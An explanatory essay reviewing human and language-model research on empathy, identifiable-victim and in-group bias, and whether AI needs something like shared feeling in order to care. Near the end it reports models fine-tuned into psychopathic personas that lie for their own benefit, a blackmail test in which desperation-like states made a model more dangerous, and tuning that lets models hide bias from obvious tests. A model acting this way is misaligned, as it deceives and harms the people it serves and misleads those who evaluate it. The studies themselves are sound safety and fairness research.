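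Courtrooms are another place where people may take one side's perspective by default. Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki examined 918,152 US sentencing records and found that introducing victim impact statements, in which victims describe how a crime affected them, did not change sentences for violent crimes. They suggest that people may already empathise with victims rather than defendants. In two experiments with mock jurors, the bare facts of a crime were enough to make participants empathise with the victim and see the defendant as less than fully human. If that happens in real trials, hearing more about the victim adds little, and jurors need a reason to consider the defendant's perspective.

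Other research suggests that people can change whose perspective they consider. Zaki and Cikara describe an experiment in which researchers persuaded some participants that empathy can be developed and others that it is fixed. The first group was more willing to spend time listening to outsiders' emotional stories. In another study, telling people that their own group values empathy increased the empathy they reported for outsiders. These studies changed what people believed about empathy and their group's expectations, which need not involve sharing anyone's feelings first.

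### When perspective-taking reduces bias

There is much evidence that perspective-taking can improve attitudes to outsiders. Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues studied whether feeling for one member of a stigmatised group improves attitudes to the whole group. According to Zaki and Cikara, imagining the person's feelings can increase concern and reduce antipathy towards both that person and other members of the group.

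Hutchings (2021), in *Perspective Taking Reduces Intergroup Bias in Visual Representations of Faces*, tested a subtler bias, in how people picture others. He gave 254 White students a personality questionnaire, then told each of them that they had a "green" or an "orange" personality, which he had actually assigned at random. Each student then wrote about a typical day in the life of a stranger with one of these personalities. He asked some to imagine the stranger's thoughts, feelings and goals, and others to write as a casual observer.

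The students then looked at 300 pairs of blurry faces and, in each pair, chose the one that looked more like the stranger. Hutchings combined their choices into an image of the face they had in mind. Other people found the faces of strangers from the student's own group more likeable and trustworthy, but the difference was smaller if the student had taken the stranger's perspective. Much of the difference came from the mouth, which looked more like a smile in some images than in others. Hutchings concludes that perspective-taking weakens this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

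Hutchings suggests that people usually exaggerate how different outsiders are, and that imagining the world from an outsider's point of view interrupts this habit. That explanation doesn't require anyone to share the outsider's feelings. It also helps explain why the exercise can work in one setting and fail in another, since Batson's participants put Sheri first for reasons other than exaggerating differences.

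The short personal descriptions in Bruneau and colleagues' team experiment also reduced bias, and the results were more encouraging for serious events, such as missing a flight to a best friend's wedding, than for minor ones. Feeling for the other team rose from 67.5 to 70.2 points and feeling for one's own team fell from 77.5 to 73.9, which narrowed the gap from 10.0 points to 3.7.

In a follow-up without teams, the descriptions made readers think the events had affected people less. Bruneau and colleagues suggest that readers judged each event in the context of the person's whole life. Losing five dollars, for example, matters more to someone short of money than to someone rich. So the descriptions may have changed readers' estimates of how much the events affected people, as well as their feelings. They also gave readers new information about each person, whereas Batson asked people to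 imagine more about a person they had all heard about. In that respect, reading the descriptions is more like asking people about themselves than imagining their perspective.

Bloom's preferred combination also has some direct support. Zaki and Cikara cite a study by Decety and Yoder in which understanding others and feeling concern for them predicted people's sensitivity to injustice significantly better than sharing feelings did. This suggests that people don't need to share feelings strongly to notice unfairness. But the correlation doesn't show that understanding makes people just, and being sensitive to injustice is not the same as dividing help fairly.

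### When it makes things worse

Perspective-taking can backfire when people compete. Eyal and colleagues describe a series of competitive negotiations in which participants who adopted their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. According to Zaki and Cikara, people in zero-sum negotiations, where one side can gain only what the other loses, acted less ethically after taking the other side's perspective. They may have expected the other side to cheat and decided to cheat first.

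This makes sense if perspective-taking uses what people already believe. If a negotiator knows little about her opponent except that he wants her money, that motive is what she will imagine when she sincerely takes his perspective, and she will trust him less than before. Epley argues similarly in *Be Mindwise* that seeing things from the other side, as countries and people in conflict are often told to do, can drive them further apart. He says they would do better to ask and listen.

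Competition does not always have this effect. Eyal and colleagues also cite negotiations in which perspective-taking increased cooperation and produced better results for both sides. In these cases, thinking only about oneself was a bad strategy, so both sides could gain from learning what the other wanted. For example, a seller who cares most about a quick sale and a buyer who cares most about the price can both benefit from understanding each other. If they are dividing a fixed sum, they cannot make such a deal, and the main thing each can learn is how the other might take advantage.

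The effect of perspective-taking also depends on power. Zaki and Cikara report that it improved how members of more powerful groups, such as Israelis and Americans, felt about less powerful ones, such as Palestinians and Mexican immigrants, but not how the less powerful groups felt about them. The less powerful groups' attitudes improved when they could tell a member of the more powerful group about their grievances, which Bruneau and Saxe call "perspective giving". People who already know what it is like to live under another group's rules may learn little from imagining that group's feelings, but may gain something from being heard.

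Better feelings between groups don't guarantee a fairer division either. In another experiment that Zaki and Cikara describe, a powerful group decided how many points to give a less powerful group. The less powerful group expected a fairer share when the two groups first discussed what they had in common than when they discussed their differences, but the powerful group did not divide the points more fairly. Zaki and Cikara warn that this kind of disappointment could lead to a sense of betrayal.

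When people are already angry, learning to respond with detachment may help more than imagining the other side's perspective more vividly. Halperin and colleagues trained some Israelis to respond to upsetting material in a cold and detached way, using examples unrelated to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Participants then read about the conflict, and those who had received the training were more supportive of policies to resolve it than those who had not. Reducing an emotion helped in this case, but the emotion was anger at the other side rather than shared suffering.

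The studies differ in too many ways for a single rule to explain them all. But perspective-taking seems most likely to reduce bias when it interrupts a stereotype, when the two sides can gain from cooperating, and when nobody else is competing for the same help. It is more likely to do harm when people use their suspicions to guess what an opponent is thinking, or when they imagine one person's suffering and then have to choose between that person and others. Most of the favourable studies measured attitudes, while Batson measured whom people would help even when doing so disadvantaged someone else. Someone could think better of every group and still move the child she had imagined ahead of others waiting for help.

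### What remains when shared feeling is gone

Removing shared feeling could help a machine most when it decides how much weight to give each person's welfare. People who imagine a child's fear tend to become concerned for that child, and this concern can make them less fair to other children. *Paradoxes of person-centred care* describes how empathy can direct medical staff's attention to one individual and away from everyone else. Software can keep its estimate of the child's fear separate from the weight it gives her welfare, but only if a designer builds it to do so. A system trained on the decisions of Batson's participants could learn to favour whoever it had just heard about.

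Designers could test for this by repeating the waiting-list experiment in two versions, keeping both children's needs the same. In one, the system would get Sheri's interview and a bare list of facts about another child. In the other, it would get that child's interview and a bare list of facts about Sheri. If the system ranks the interviewed child first in both versions, it is either giving that child extra weight or treating a lack of detail as a lack of need.

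A system with nothing resembling feeling would still misjudge what people need. The human evidence suggests that it should ask them rather than infer their needs from the information it already has, especially when they differ from the people it has most information about. But some people play down their suffering, and others can't describe it well. Asking also makes selection more important, because a system can only ask people it can reach. If a charity's software interviews every family that phones, it will have better information about those families than about any others, and families without a phone will be worse off than if it had asked nobody.

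## Do language models show the same biases?

Bloom and Cameron disagree about why human empathy is biased, but both have suggested that a chatbot's empathy may not be. For *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom gave ChatGPT prompts inspired by classic empathy experiments. Unlike people, it did not avoid expressing empathy for strangers or express less empathy over time, and it expressed empathy equally for different groups. It also declined to unfairly favor people it had expressed empathy for, citing norms of fairness. By contrast, most of Batson's participants who imagined Sheri Summers's feelings moved her up the waiting list.

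These were informal tests of one chatbot. Batson's experiment is also well known, so ChatGPT's training text probably included descriptions of it and the lesson readers usually draw from it. A harder test would use unfamiliar cases and many models, and make the models decide who gets what.

The meaning of proximity bias is also less obvious for a language model, which has no race, home town or family. A model might favour people who resemble the user, people who resemble the character it is prompted to play, or people from the countries that its training text describes most fully. The identifiable-victim effect is easier to test because it does not depend on who the donor is.

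### One child or millions of people

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) adapted the classic charity experiments for 16 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from nine developers. The ten experiments produced 51,955 usable answers. For each prompt, the model read a description of people in need, chose how many whole dollars of a hypothetical $5 to give, and then rated ten feelings from 1 to 7. Five were words for distress, such as "alarmed" and "upset", and five for concern, such as "compassionate" and "tender".

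In the basic experiment, some prompts told the story of one named person and others gave statistics about millions of people short of food. The models gave an average of $4.06 to the identified victim and $3.79 to the statistical victims. The difference of 27 cents amounts to an effect size of *d* = 0.22, about twice what Lee and Feeley found in people. But the models varied enormously, as this selection shows:

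| Model | Identified victim | Statistical victims | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
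| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Eight of the 16 models gave significantly more to the identified victim, and two gave significantly more to the statistical victims. The other six showed no reliable difference, but two of those gave the full $5 every time, so the experiment could not have revealed a preference in them. Because the effect differs in direction between models, the average depends heavily on which models a researcher includes.

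Effect sizes for models are also hard to compare with those for people. An effect size divides the difference between two averages by how much the answers vary, and one model's repeated answers can vary far less than the answers of different people. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, a difference of only 5 cents produces an effect size of −0.30.

Raiyan explains the variation by suggesting that models tuned to be helpful show the effect most strongly, while models trained to reason at length reverse it. DeepSeek-R1 fits this pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 also reason before they answer, and both favoured the identified victim. Testing one model with its reasoning switched on and off would be more convincing.

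### Names, stories and numbers

A name seems to have mattered less to the models than a story. In one experiment, Raiyan started with "a person in need" and added details one at a time. Saying that the person was seven years old increased donations the most, by 38 cents. Adding that she was a girl named Rokia who lived in Bamako reduced them to $3.27, and only a full story brought them back to $3.62. In the basic experiment, the identified victim had a story and the statistical victims did not, so the 27 cents may partly reflect a preference for stories. Hart and colleagues criticised the original human experiment for a similar reason.

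The models did not show Kogut and Ritov's preference for one identified child over an identified group. Without identifying details, they gave a single victim $3.33 and a group of eight $3.13. With a full description of everyone, they gave the single victim $3.60 and the group $3.59. Bruneau and colleagues' team experiment suggested that equally detailed information about everyone might reduce bias, and in these models it removed the single victim's advantage.

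When Raiyan varied the number of people in need from one to three million, the models' average donation fell from $3.29 to $2.38. A donor could reasonably give more as the number rises, as Raiyan assumes a rational donor would, or give the same amount each time, since $5 buys the same amount of food whether one person or three million people are hungry. Giving less is harder to defend, and it resembles the compassion fade that Västfjäll and colleagues found in students. However, the number of victims explained only 6% of the variation in donations and had no effect on some models' donations.

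People who can compare one victim with several usually prefer to help the larger number, but the models did not. When they had to divide $5 between Rokia and a fund for statistical victims, they gave her an average of $2.47, almost twice the $1.28 they gave the fund, and kept the rest. Raiyan nevertheless lists comparison as a way to reduce the effect, because the average donation in the joint condition was about midway between the averages for the two separate appeals. The division of the $5 is the more direct test.

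Raiyan's paper is a single-author preprint, so it needs independent confirmation. Several of its significance tests seem to count every answer as a separate observation. Thousands of answers from the same 16 models provide less evidence than answers from thousands of independent donors, so the results are probably less certain than the published *p*-values suggest. The effect size also depended on the prompts: it was 0.14 in the experiment on comparison but around 1 or higher in one on cultural distance.

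The money was hypothetical, but that may matter less for a model than for a person. People give less freely when the money is their own, but software that distributes a charity's funds never spends its own money. A bigger problem is that a charity would rarely ask its software how much of $5 to give. It would have the software read and rank hundreds of applications, and a model might behave differently on that task.

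### Did distress cause the donations?

Raiyan also tested whether the models' ratings of their own feelings could explain their donations. In the experiment with one or eight victims, reported distress statistically accounted for 27% of the effect of identification, and reported concern for 6%. If the ratings measured real states, this would support Bloom's suspicion that unpleasant feelings about another's suffering direct help towards identified victims.

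However, the models rated their feelings after deciding how much to give. A language model's later answers can depend on what it has already written, so a model that has just given $5 may report strong distress to match. In that case, the distress would not explain the donation. Even taken at face value, the ratings leave two-thirds of the effect unexplained.

Raiyan accepts that the ratings may only reproduce the answers expected of a person, a problem they share with the questionnaires that Williams and Rosman gave to earlier models.

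Researchers could look inside the models to check whether the emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found are more active when a model reads about Rokia than when it reads statistics, as Raiyan suggests. They could then suppress those representations and see whether donations became more equal. If so, something that functions like distress would be part of the cause, though this would not show that the model felt it.

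### Whose feelings do models rate as stronger?

Bias can also enter when a model estimates how badly off someone is. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, tested this with 6,050 short accounts of emotional events, such as feeling sad after a series of job rejections. They told a model to take on an identity, such as a white person, and said that the account came from a white person, a Black person or someone else. The model rated the intensity of the writer's emotion from 0 to 100. They tested four racial or ethnic groups, 21 nationalities and five religions, using seven versions of the prompt.

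The models usually rated an emotion as more intense when the writer belonged to the same group as the character the model was playing. This was true in 77 of the 84 combinations of model, type of group and prompt. Averaged across all settings, the gap was 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the four. For religion, Llama-3.1-70B often rated the emotion as slightly more intense when the writer belonged to a different group.

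These scores are easy to misread because they are not points on the 100-point scale. For each pair of identities, such as a Japanese character reading a Brazilian's account, Hou and colleagues averaged the ratings across all the events. They then expressed the gap in standard deviations of those averages. Averages over thousands of events may hardly differ from one pair to another, in which case even a tiny gap is a large fraction of a standard deviation. Mistral-7B's nationality gap with the default prompt was 0.72 standard deviations, which sounds substantial, but one standard deviation was only 0.76 points:

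0.72 × 0.76 ≈ 0.5 points out of 100

The same calculation gives a rough size for each model's gap with the default prompt:

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 points | 29 points | 37 points |
| Qwen-2-7B | 5 points | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | −0.2 points |

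Llama-3.1-8B's gap is very large, but the gaps in Mistral-7B and the larger Llama would rarely affect a decision. In the earlier invented example, an error of about 10 points changed who received help, but an error of half a point would not have.

Even the large gap is hard to interpret, because the models were playing characters. A model trained on text about human prejudice might predict that a person from one group would underestimate another group's feelings, and rate them accordingly, even if it wouldn't underestimate anyone's feelings when it has no assigned identity. Consistent with this, Llama-3.1-8B's nationality gap grew from 2.40 to 3.78 when the prompt told it to stay in "strict accordance" with its assigned identity. It gave its lowest average rating when playing a Palestinian reading accounts by an Israeli. A company that gave a chatbot a nationality could still bring this bias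 into its product.

All four models date from 2024, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. It includes only one pair of models from the same family, so the near-zero gap in the largest model is weak evidence that the bias shrinks as models grow.

Tests that change only one fact about a user can also exaggerate its importance. Malik and colleagues scored models' replies from 0 to 2 on how far they explored users' feelings. When Llama-3-70B was told only that a user was 55 or older, its score fell by 0.67. When it was also told the user's gender and culture, being 55 or older lowered the score by 0.003. Real users reveal many things about themselves at once, so tests that change one fact may not predict how a model will treat them.

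### Who gets the money?

A more recent test, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), gave 14 models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk based the requests on real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe and used names to suggest each applicant's race and gender. The models rated some requests individually, ranked small groups of requests, and divided $10,000 among the applicants.

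Some groups of requests were identical except for the names, which made it obvious that Lukk was testing for discrimination. In others, the applicants also had different stories, and he varied which names went with which stories so that he could still measure the effect of the names. When the test was obvious, the models nearly always divided the money equally, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. The gap rose to $121 when the test was disguised. Both gaps are small compared with the $2,500 each applicant would get if four shared the money equally, but the obvious test missed most of the bias.

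If Inzlicht and colleagues changed only which group a person belonged to, ChatGPT may have recognised the questions as a test for bias. Its even-handed answers would then be weak evidence of how it responds when a prompt doesn't look like a test.

The task also affected which groups the models favoured. They favoured ethnic minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but disadvantaged some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. Lukk argues that such differences explain why earlier studies contradict each other. In one study he reviews, Nghiem and colleagues found that models preferred female names when choosing between job candidates, but proposed lower salaries for women when considering candidates individually.

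The reason an applicant needed money mattered far more than race or gender. Some of Lukk's applicants for help with rent had lost their jobs because their employer's sales were weak. Others had lost theirs for missing shifts because of drinking, and some of these said they had since started treatment. Models favoured people whose problems had outside causes, as the public tends to. This effect was several to about ten times as large as the demographic gaps.

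People disagree about whether this is a bias. Two tenants facing eviction need the rent equally, whatever caused their problems, so a system with equal welfare weights would favour one only if it expected the money to do that tenant more good. Lukk does not try to settle whether models should copy the public's judgements about who deserves help. The result shows designers that a system can treat races almost equally and still give very different amounts to people in equal need.

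In an experiment on cultural distance, Raiyan tested whether models favor victims of some nationalities over others. On average, the models gave $4.08 to identified victims from nearby places, such as the United States, and $3.80 to those from distant places, such as sub-Saharan Africa. The gap for statistical victims was only 8 cents. This suggests that a personal story can bring out a preference for culturally closer people. However, Raiyan attributes much of the gap to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to nearby victims and $2.76 to distant ones.

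### Family and strangers

The most familiar kind of proximity bias is helping a stranger less than one's own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether language models show the same bias. They used dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with relatives of the person deciding.

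Nearly all 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by between 5 and 15 percentage points. Models that followed rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, whose answers shifted by 12.2 points when relatives were involved, 10.5 points when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 points when the benefits were explicit.

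On average, the models' shifts came in the reverse order, with explicit benefits having the largest effect and family the smallest. This suggests that models weigh these considerations differently from people. It does not prove that models favour relatives less than people do, since a model could respond most to benefits and still shift by 12 points for family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions, responding more to suffering and family than to benefits.

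In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that broke bones, and the culprits ranged from strangers to relatives of the witness. For each case, the researchers asked whether it was right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

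The models nearly always said that reporting was right, but they predicted that people would often protect friends and relatives. In a case where a witness discovers their best friend burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report the friend, but that people would not, because of loyalty. The models' decisions about what they themselves would do were usually closer to what they judged right than to what they predicted people would do.

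So the models predicted that people would be loyal to family but made less allowance for that loyalty in their own decisions, though they too reported relatives less often than strangers. The comparison also relies mostly on the models' own predictions of human behaviour. If those predictions exaggerate how often people protect their families, the comparison will make the models look more impartial than they are.

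The researchers worry that a model with rigid principles will be insensitive to people's relationships. That could be a serious fault in a chatbot that advises someone about a brother's crime, but indifference to who a patient's relatives are would be an advantage in software that allocates hospital beds.

Asking models about their principles is not enough, because a model can agree with impartial help and still favour an individual. In an older study, *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2023 and 2024 how far they agreed with statements in favour of helping everyone impartially, even when this requires self-sacrifice. On a scale from 1 to 7, the public averages 3.65. Ten of the models scored significantly higher, one as high as 6.14, while two large models scored significantly lower. Llama 3 70B scored 4.01, slightly above the public,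 yet in Raiyan's experiment the instruction-tuned version gave $5.00 to one identified victim and $4.01 to millions of others.

### How bias could arise without feeling

A model can learn these patterns without feeling anything. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in human writing. Suppose that in this writing, people who read about one hungry girl usually donate, while people who read about millions of hungry people usually discuss policy. A model that has learned this pattern has in effect learned an uneven welfare weight, and will tend to give more after a story than after a statistic, whether or not it has any counterpart of the donors' feelings.

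Developers then usually tune the model, partly by asking people which of two replies they prefer and training the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. If people prefer replies that respond warmly to a personal story, this can teach the model to favour whoever has a story, even if nobody intends it to.

Raiyan tested Llama 3 70B before and after tuning, which provides a partial test of these explanations. The untuned version already gave 86 cents more to the identified victim, which suggests that training text alone can produce the effect. After tuning, the gap grew only to 99 cents. Raiyan argues that tuning amplifies the effect because the effect size rose from 0.47 to 1.38, but it rose mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less.

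This does not rule out amplification, because the tuned model gave identified victims the full $5 and the limit may have hidden a larger preference for them. But the two versions can differ in more than preference tuning, as Raiyan acknowledges, and one pair of models is weak evidence for a general claim.

Tuning may also teach a model to conceal a bias. Lukk cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models wrote positive things about African Americans when asked directly, but made negative associations when a speaker's dialect implied their race. Preference tuning appeared to widen this gap. This is another reason to prefer disguised tests, since tuning can teach a model to treat people equally in the cases its developers thought to check without changing how it treats them elsewhere.

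### Which fixes have researchers tested?

The simplest fix is to ask a model to think before it decides. Raiyan compared four versions of the donation prompt, three of which included instructions to reason step by step. The standard instructions were to consider the situation, what a donation would achieve and how to spend charitable money effectively. The empathetic instructions focused on the victims' experiences and suffering, and the utilitarian ones on lives saved per dollar and total welfare.

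| Reasoning prompt | Identified victim | Statistical victims | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Standard step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the effect size, although in people analytical thinking tends to reduce donations to identified victims. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence the model writes makes the next one more sympathetic. This is plausible, but Raiyan did not test it by analysing the models' reasoning.

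The utilitarian prompt removed the average gap, mainly by raising donations to statistical victims by 40 cents. This is a better result than in people, whose donations to statistical victims did not rise when they thought analytically. But the average includes models with opposite biases. A prompt that corrects Kimi K2.5's bias could make a model like GPT-5.2, which already favoured statistical victims, favour them even more.

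Telling models about the identifiable-victim effect made it stronger. Raiyan reports that 94.5% of models could correctly explain the effect when asked, but reading about it before donating reduced what they gave to statistical victims and not what they gave to identified ones, so the gap widened from 36 to 54 cents. By contrast, when Small, Loewenstein and Slovic taught people about the effect, those people gave less to the identified victim. Raiyan also told models that such favouritism was irrational and that they should treat cases consistently, but they favoured the identified victim about as much as with other wordings.

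In another experiment, models did either arithmetic or a word-association exercise about feelings before deciding how much to donate. They gave identified victims $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the exercise about feelings, while donations to statistical victims barely differed. Raiyan therefore recommends arithmetic to reduce the bias. But no group skipped both exercises, so the arithmetic may have had no effect and the exercise about feelings may have increased the bias.

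Sauter and Schirmer used a method similar to the one behind the emotion vectors to find directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations for details such as relatives and vivid suffering. When they subtracted one of these directions, the model responded less to that kind of detail, and its scores on tests of general ability fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. Developers can control how strongly this method adjusts the model, which is hard to do with written instructions. So far, they have tested it only on one small model and on dilemmas about breaking rules, not on decisions about who should receive aid.

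A developer considering any of these fixes should therefore test it on the actual model and task, using disguised cases, and measure the effect in dollars or places on a waiting list. The developer should also check whether people in equal need receive equal help after the change, because narrowing the average gap can leave some of them worse off.

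## Does an AI need something like shared feeling in order to care?

Researchers have mostly tried to make language models fairer by changing their instructions or adjusting their activations. Some neuroscientists doubt that this will ever be enough, because a system that cannot be hurt has no reason of its own to avoid hurting others. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on understanding emotions and performing sympathy. They think leaving out feeling promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that preventing harm requires "artificially vulnerable" AI with the full range of human empathy.

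Other writers make a similar-sounding claim about what deserves to be called care. *Why care resists coding*, a paper on medical AI, holds that simulated feeling can copy the surface of empathy but lacks its moral basis, which includes sensitivity to vulnerability. *The compassion illusion* likewise describes a machine's sympathy as signalling without moral participation. Someone who defines care this way could watch a machine treat patients perfectly for years and still deny that it cared. Christov-Moore and colleagues, by contrast, predict that machines without feeling will do harm, which experiments can test.

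### A machine with something to lose

In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable compares chatbots to sociopaths. Sociopaths can learn which reactions other people expect without feeling anything, but this knowledge hardly stops them from doing harm. Developers similarly train chatbots to predict emotions and respond with suitable sympathy. Human sociopaths at least fear punishment, but machines don't. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist who worked on *Preventing antisocial robots*, adds that rules can't cover every case, because a system flexible enough to do good things that nobody anticipated can also do bad ones. Crable's example is surgery-scheduling software that starts to put patients with better-paying insurance ahead of sicker ones.

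The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, another of the paper's authors, tells Crable that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". He and Kingson Man had proposed machines with a sense of their own vulnerability in 2019, and he has since patented the idea. Combined with later work by Man and others, the proposal goes roughly like this:

1. The machine monitors internal variables that stand for its own health, such as battery charge or damage.
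2. Damage makes it worse at looking after itself, so it has a lot to lose by letting the variables drift.
3. It learns to prefer actions that bring the variables back into balance.
4. It infers from people's expressions and behaviour how they are doing.
5. Their condition affects its own variables, so hurting someone upsets its own balance.

Suppose a robot is helping a patient out of bed and grips his arm too hard. He winces, the robot infers that he is in pain, and its own distress rises. That distress leads it to loosen its grip, even though nobody wrote a specific rule about gripping arms.

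Most of this list only gives the machine a reason to protect itself. Its restraint towards the patient depends on the link between his condition and its own, which is the coupling in the earlier formula for distress. Crable describes a version in which "undesired actions" disturb the machine's health and good actions restore it. If designers choose which actions are undesired, they have still written a list of rules and tied it to the machine's health.

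### Agents that shared food

Yoshida and Man's simulations test this idea most directly. In the simplest one, an agent with access to food can either eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Each agent is either fed or hungry. A fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and the run ends early if either agent stays hungry for ten steps.

Yoshida and Man compared four agents. The first knew only its own state. The second could also observe its partner's hunger, which they call cognitive empathy. The third could not observe its partner, but the partner's hunger added to its own distress with a coupling of 0.5. The fourth had both the observation and the coupling. Only the two agents with the coupling learned to share reliably, and the same was true when the agent had to carry food along a corridor to its partner. With observation alone, the pair survived about 350 steps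 on average, compared with about 2,100 for coupling alone and up to 2,800 for both.

The agent that had the coupling but could not see its partner's state passed food whether or not the partner was hungry. The agent with both passed food when it was needed, because shared distress led it to give and it could see when its partner was hungry.

In another simulation, both agents could move around a field, and an agent that ran too low on energy could not move until its partner fed it. Although either agent might need rescuing, they did not learn to help each other without the coupling. This is evidence against the idea that vulnerability alone will make a machine considerate.

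It is less clear that the coupling has to be anything like shared feeling. In the food-sharing simulation, hunger gives an agent a distress of about 3.00, and being fed gives it 0.05. Suppose the agent with the food is fed and its partner is hungry. Looking one step ahead, its expected distress is:

| Action | No coupling | Coupling of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass the food | 0.35 | 0.37 |

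Without a coupling, the agent eats the food no matter how well it can see its partner's hunger, because passing the food only adds a risk of going hungry itself. Any coupling above about 0.1 makes passing the better choice, but a welfare weight of the same size would lead to the same choice, as it did for the invented fund. The experiment shows that an agent needs some motive to help and that knowledge doesn't supply one, but it doesn't show that the motive has to be a feeling.

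Yoshida and Man (2024) draw this more modest conclusion in an earlier version of the research, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They write that the result suggests agents need "some form of intrinsic motivation" beyond keeping themselves in balance. Giving weight to others' welfare would meet that requirement.

### Are chatbots like psychopaths?

The comparison with sociopaths relies on evidence that people can understand others without responding to their distress. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 review by the psychologist Blair, which found that people with psychopathic traits respond less to others' distress but can still tell what others think and feel. This is good evidence that cognitive empathy doesn't depend on affective empathy.

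Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, found a similar pattern among ordinary people. They gave 277 adults questionnaires and tasks covering empathy, risk-taking, moral dilemmas and lying, then used a statistical method that discards measures adding little to a prediction. Only four measures helped to predict psychopathy scores. The best predictor was taking pleasure in other people's pain, followed by a lack of what the questionnaire calls affective resonance. Being male and being younger contributed slightly. The method discarded cognitive empathy. These were mostly self-reports, though, and someone willing to admit to callousness on one questionnaire will probably admit to it on another.

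According to Lulla and colleagues, the "affective resonance" scale covers concern, sympathy and compassion. So the people with high psychopathy scores reported little concern, but the study did not measure whether they shared anyone's feelings. People with psychopathy tend to lack both concern and shared feeling, which makes it hard to say which of the two normally restrains people. If it is concern, designers should build that, with or without shared feeling.

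Fabes and colleagues also point out that a person with psychopathic traits has an affective system that responds weakly, while a language model has none. This difference matters because psychopaths have desires as well as weak sympathy. A con man, for example, wants his victim's money and lacks the sympathy that would stop most people from taking it. A system with no feelings would lack both the greed and the sympathy. It becomes dangerous if training has given it goals that conflict with people's interests, and its designers can then try to change those goals as well as add a restraint.

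Lulla and colleagues also tested language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. They trained each model to answer personality questionnaires as the most psychopathic, narcissistic or manipulative respondent would. Models trained on all three types of questionnaire then endorsed harmful acts in 44% of dilemmas where the harm had no good justification, up from 22% before training. They also took about 48% of their opportunities to lie for their own benefit at someone else's expense, up from 34%. The models trained only on the psychopathy questionnaire rated their own cognitive empathy about as highly as before, so their profile resembled the human one.

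However, the original models had no more affective machinery than the retrained ones. If lacking it were enough to make a system behave like a psychopath, both should have behaved equally badly. The difference in their behavior came from training on a few dozen questionnaire items.

Language models may also have affective machinery, even though nobody designed it. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion vectors that influence what a model does. A psychopath is dangerous partly because he feels too little, but in their blackmail test, the model became more dangerous when something like desperation had more influence on it.

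### Training a model to treat others as itself

A different approach tries to make a model's representation of other people more like its representation of itself. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio tested whether this would make AI systems more honest. They took the idea from extreme altruists, whose brain responses to their own pain and to other people's overlap unusually strongly. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap than usual.

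Their training used pairs of prompts. One tells the model that "you" plan to steal an item and asks which room you would suggest to yourself. The other is the same, except that a man called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The model processes both prompts, and the researchers record its activations at one chosen layer. Call these *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for the prompt about itself, and *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on for the prompt about Bob. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the average squared difference:

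*L* = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

Here *n* is the number of activations. If a layer had only three, with values of 2, 5 and 1 for the first prompt and 4, 5 and 0 for the second, the loss would be (4 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.7. Training adjusts the model a little at a time to make the two sets of numbers more alike, without specifying which room the model should name.

The reasoning is that a liar has to keep the answer he believes separate from the answer he gives. If a model processes a question from Bob in much the same way as a question from itself, giving Bob a different answer should be harder.

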